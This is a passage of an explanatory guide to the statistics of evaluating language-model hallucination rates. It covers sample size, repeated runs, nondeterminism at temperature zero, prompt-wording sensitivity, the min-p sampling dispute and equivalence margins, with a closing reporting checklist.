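Questions about the same contract tend to succeed or fail together. With m questions per contract and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the variance of the average rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten questions per contract and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.9, so 900 questions give only as much information as about 470 independent ones. It is better to use many contracts with one or two questions each. The calculations that follow assume one question per contract.

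### More questions or more runs

At temperatures above zero, the model may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Suppose it always gets 1.5% of the questions wrong, gets another 7% wrong in half of the runs, and always gets the rest right. Its average error rate is 1.5% + 3.5% = 5%.

A measured rate can miss this average because the sample happened to contain hard or easy questions, or because the runs were lucky or unlucky. With n questions and K runs of each, the variance of the measured rate is

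B/n + W/(nK).

B is the variance in the chance of error between questions, which is 0.03 in this example. W is the average variance between runs of the same question. Here, 7% of the questions fail half the time, and each of those has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so W is 0.07 × 0.25 = 0.0175. The standard error is the square root of the total variance, and about 95% of measured rates fall within two standard errors of the true rate.

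| Questions | Runs of each | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.97 points |
| 500 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.80 points |
| 500 | Unlimited | – | 0.77 points |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.34 points |

Running the same questions eight times takes eight times as much compute as running them once, but it reduces the standard error by less than a fifth, because repeated runs don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. Using the same compute to run eight times as many questions once each reduces the standard error by almost two thirds.

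Treating eight runs of 500 questions as 4,000 independent answers is a common mistake. It would give a standard error of 0.34 points when the true figure is 0.80. Counting only the variation between runs would give 0.21. Messing found that the published margins of error on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of models that work in a command line, also count only the variation between runs of the same 89 tasks. Those margins separate four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models on the leaderboard. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, the margins overlapped for all 16 pairs.

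A pilot with two runs per question is enough to estimate W, which is half the share of questions whose outcome differs between the runs. In the example, that share would be 3.5%. If the company only cares about a fixed list of questions, the B/n term disappears and repeated runs become much more useful.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose the company wants to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, which means that it would detect a true rise of this size four times in five. If the two conditions use different questions, each needs

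n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.05 and 0.07 this gives about 2,200 questions per condition, or 4,400 in all.

A test that uses the same questions in both conditions needs far fewer of them. The number needed then depends on how many questions change outcome. If 3% go from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, 4% change and the difference is still two points. The bracketed part of the formula becomes 0.04 − 0.02² = 0.0396, and about 780 questions are enough.

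The 4% is an assumption that a pilot should check. In the example with B and W, 3.5% of questions change outcome between two runs at the same setting. If a higher temperature also turned 2% of the questions from always right to always wrong, 5.5% would change and the company would need about 1,070 questions.

Repeated runs help more in such paired comparisons than in estimating a single rate, because differences in difficulty between questions cancel out and variation between runs makes up more of the remaining variation. With 500 questions in this example, eight runs at each temperature reduce the standard error of the difference by a third, from 1.04 to 0.69 points.

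Detecting a change in a method's benefit between conditions (an interaction) takes many more questions than detecting the benefit itself. Suppose a method lowers the hallucination rate from 7% to 5% on short inputs but only from 7% to 6% on long ones, losing half its benefit. Detecting this one-point loss takes about 18,000 questions per condition if every condition has its own questions. It takes about 6,200 per condition if the same questions are run with and without the method at each length and 4% of them change outcome. Few hallucination benchmarks are that large, so most tests can detect only big changes in a method's benefit.

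### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At T = 0 the program always takes the token with the highest score, so W should be zero, but in practice the scores vary slightly. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result depends on the order in which numbers are added. With three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

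A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the chip adds up the numbers for each one. The same prompt can produce slightly different scores for candidate tokens at busy and quiet times. Different chips and software versions have similar effects. These differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score, but one changed token can alter everything after it. If this happened at one token in 10,000, it would affect 0.05% of five-token answers and 39% of 5,000-token reasoning texts.

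Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which this kind of variation produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points at T = 0. Roig's fabrication rates for one model at T = 0 differed by 2.4 points between two servers of the same type. A company that runs its own model can remove most of the variation by fixing the hardware, the software and the number of requests per batch. A company that uses a commercial service should repeat the T = 0 runs on different days, because repeats within the same minute may share a server and understate the variation.

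An answer that is the same on every run can still change after a small change to the prompt, because that change can reverse the choice between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

### Changing the wording

Customers won't phrase their questions the way the company's test does. Testing several wordings shows whether a result depends on the wording, as long as every version has the same correct answer.

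In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered existing benchmark questions by paraphrasing them or adding typos, extra spaces, quotation marks and personas. They counted a variant as equivalent if the right answer stayed the same and no necessary information was lost, and their program left equations alone. GPT-5 then checked 2,400 examples of the four riskiest changes and found five failures. Splitting a phrase such as "greater than", for instance, can change a question's logic. On a smaller sample, GPT-5's verdicts agreed with human experts' 94% of the time.

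Messing instead varied the prompt around the questions and required every version to keep the same task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring. One version didn't meet this requirement because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the output limit cut off many replies. Without this version, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Including it and scoring the incomplete replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

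Equivalence is hardest to guarantee when the aim is to find wordings that cause errors. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to paraphrase factual questions so that other models would get them wrong. Changing a question's meaning is an easy way to do that, so a paraphrase earned no reward if DeepSeek-V3 judged that it had done so. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87% of the trained model's paraphrases as equivalent, while human annotators accepted 83% in a sample of 100 questions. Some of the errors may therefore come from paraphrases that changed the question's meaning.

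Published estimates of how much prompt wording matters seem to conflict. Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance to wording in most open-weight models and more than 25% in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Messing attributes 2.7% to it on MMLU. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8%. In the political texts studied by Amayuelas and colleagues, 88% of the variance was between prompts for the same model, language and topic, and this share was the same at temperature zero.

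Much of the disagreement arises because the percentages describe different variances. Romanou and colleagues divide up the variance of single answers, while Messing divides up the variance of an average over many questions and wordings. For example, if differences between questions and changes of outcome between wordings each have a variance of 0.03 in single answers, wording accounts for half of the total. In an average over 200 questions and four wordings, the question variance shrinks to 0.03/200 and the wording variance to 0.03/800. Wording then accounts for 20% of the total, although the model is just as sensitive to wording as before.

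The severity of the changes also matters. The standard typo setting in *Brittlebench* gave each word a 50% chance of an error. The four acceptable prompts in Messing's MMLU test were much more alike, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across them.

Romanou and colleagues ran each variant once, so they describe their estimate as an upper limit that includes variation between runs. Guessing also inflates the estimate. If a model picks at random among four options each time, the outcome changes from one wording to the next, and their formula attributes all of the variance to wording. Guessing may help explain why wording accounted for more than half of the variance on GPQA, a very difficult science test. Romanou and colleagues instead suggest that the models had reached similar levels of knowledge.

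The number of wordings per question also affects the result. Yu and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and measured how often one paraphrase led to a wrong answer, and how often at least one of five did. These are the results on a set of simple factual questions, with a last column calculated as if each paraphrase failed independently:

| Model | One paraphrase | At least one of five | At least one of five, if independent |
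|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 51.4% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8% | 71.1% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 73.7% | 90% |

The observed rates for five paraphrases are lower than they would be if failures were independent, so the failures are concentrated on certain questions. In DeepSeek-V3, a question that fails under one paraphrase usually fails under others. Because the training rewarded paraphrases that caused errors, the rates show what can go wrong rather than what ordinary users would see. The test also uses only questions the model first answered correctly, so its accuracy could not improve. Asking each original question five more times would show how many failures occur without any change of wording.

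Wording can even determine whether a mitigation method helps or hurts. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their paraphrases and tested it with eight new paraphrases of each question. Average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 26.4%, but the model became more consistent without learning more facts. The share of questions it got right under every paraphrase rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it got right under at least one fell from 38.3% to 35.4%.

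In the contract test, the wording of the instruction deserves the most attention. An awkwardly phrased question is equally awkward with the instruction on and off, so much of its effect cancels out of the gain. The instruction's own wording affects only one side of the comparison. If different wordings of it produce rates with a standard deviation of one point, the variance gains a term of 0.0001/V, where V is the number of wordings:

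| Questions | Wordings of the instruction | Standard error of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.40 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1.05 points |
| 500, split between wordings | 5 | 1.07 points |

Adding four more versions of the instruction helps about as much as adding 4,500 questions. Ignoring this term also does more harm as a test grows. When Messing compared chatbots using one judge and one prompt, the usual 95% intervals were about right with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they contained the target value only 78% of the time because they had narrowed around the result of a single configuration.

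### Choosing the best setting

A tester who tries many settings and reports only the best result will overstate how good that setting is. If ten settings are equally good and each measured rate has an independent standard error of one point, the best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than it is, on average. A method tested at ten settings would then seem to beat an equally good method tested at one.

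This problem is at the centre of the dispute over min-p sampling, the rule that drops tokens far less probable than the top one. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, reported that min-p produced better and more varied text than rival methods, especially at high temperatures. These are their accuracies for Mistral-7B on school mathematics:

| Sampling method | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
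|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 36.09% | 27.67% | 0.68% | 0% | 0% |
| Min-p | 35.18% | 30.86% | 18.42% | 6.21% | 0% |

Min-p and top-p both score highest at T = 0.7, where top-p leads by a margin within the standard error of 1 to 1.5 points. Min-p scores clearly higher at T = 1.5, but someone free to choose the temperature would gain nothing from it on this test.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, examined this more widely by testing four sampling methods on the same kind of mathematics problems. They used nine models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version (18 in all). They tested 31 temperatures and, for each method except plain sampling, six values of its own setting. To equalise the tuning effort, they drew N settings at random for each method, kept the best score and averaged it over 150 repeats, for every N up to 100. In a blog post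 of the same title, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of sampling method made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three.

Nguyen and colleagues objected that the critics had prompted most of the models in a format meant only for Llama. The critics repeated the sweep with the standard format and got nearly the same results, except that min-p scored higher for two versions of Gemma 2.

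The critics also found that the original evaluation of creative writing, which used a language model as judge, tuned min-p over about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as plain sampling. They then made 12 comparisons between min-p and its rivals in the original human ratings, using the settings meant to give varied text. Five favoured min-p at the 5% significance level, but only one did after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without a correction, 12 independent tests at that level have a 46% chance of at least one false positive.

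In the revised paper, Nguyen and colleagues defend comparisons at fixed temperatures because users typically pick one temperature and keep it. They also compared 20 settings per method on accuracy and variety, and found that min-p offered the better trade-off. They cite outside evaluations that support their results and report a second study with human raters, which they say confirmed the first. Schaeffer and colleagues read the second study differently, since min-p had an advantage only under conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere.

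Both sides can be right, because they compare different things. Min-p doesn't seem to raise the best achievable accuracy in mathematics, but it loses less accuracy when the temperature is too high. Comparing only the best settings would miss this robustness to temperature. None of these experiments measured hallucination.

In the contract test, the company should tune any adjustable settings on one set of questions and measure the gain on another. It should also tune the system without the instruction as carefully as the system with it.

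### When no difference counts as robustness

Suppose the company measures error rates of 5% at T = 0 and 7% at T = 1, using a separate set of 500 questions at each temperature. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.18), but that doesn't show the model is robust to temperature. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 4.9 points, so the error rate could nearly double. A test of this size would miss a true two-point rise almost three times in four. Smaller tests are even less likely to find a significant difference, so a tester could make any model look robust by asking too few questions.

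To show robustness, the company needs an equivalence margin, the largest difference it would consider unimportant. It sets the margin before seeing the results and then checks whether the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside it. This is the same as running two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a rise larger than the margin and one to rule out a fall larger than the margin. With a margin of two points, the results could look like this:

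| Measured rise | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant at 5% | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1.5 | −2.0 to 3.0 | No | Undecided |
| 0.5 points | 0.5 | −0.3 to 1.3 | No | Robust within the margin |
| 1.2 points | 0.4 | 0.5 to 1.9 | Yes | Robust within the margin, with a small real effect |
| 3.0 points | 0.5 | 2.2 to 3.8 | Yes | Sensitive |

A significant difference can therefore be compatible with robustness, and a non-significant one can be inconclusive. Schaeffer and colleagues also give no margin for their conclusion that all samplers perform about the same, and they write that it needs more research.

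If temperature truly has no effect and 4% of paired outcomes change in either direction, a test needs about 860 questions to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within two percentage points. The contract test's 900 unanswerable questions would be enough. Halving the margin to one point would require four times as many questions.

Showing that the instruction's benefit is stable takes more questions. Suppose the instruction changes 10% of outcomes at each of two settings and lowers fabrication by six percentage points at both. The company would need about 1,800 questions to show that the two reductions differ by less than three points. With 900 questions, it could only show that they differ by less than about four points.

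The margin also depends on the fabrication rate. A difference of two percentage points may be unimportant when the rate is 40%, but at 3% it is most of the errors. A company with a low rate might instead use a relative margin, such as requiring the method to remove at least 40% of fabrications at every setting.

A claim that an instruction works at every setting is only as strong as the result at the weakest one. If the instruction passes at eight combinations of length and temperature and the ninth is undecided, the company can't call it robust across the whole range. Because every test has to succeed, the company doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, but it would if it were searching many combinations for any sign of a problem.

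### What to report

- The exact model version, the hardware or provider, the dates, and the check that each setting took effect.
- All levels of each factor, and any combinations the tester left out.
- The numbers of right, wrong, abstaining and failed replies in every condition, with the method on and off.
- The numbers of questions, documents, wordings and runs, and whether all conditions share the same questions.
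- Margins of error that allow for new questions and wordings as well as new runs.
- How the tester checked that different wordings had the same right answer, and how many failed.
- The number of settings tried for each method, including the baseline, and the questions used to choose among them.
- The change in the method's gain between settings, in points and as a share of errors, with an interval.
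- The equivalence margin, and when the tester set it.
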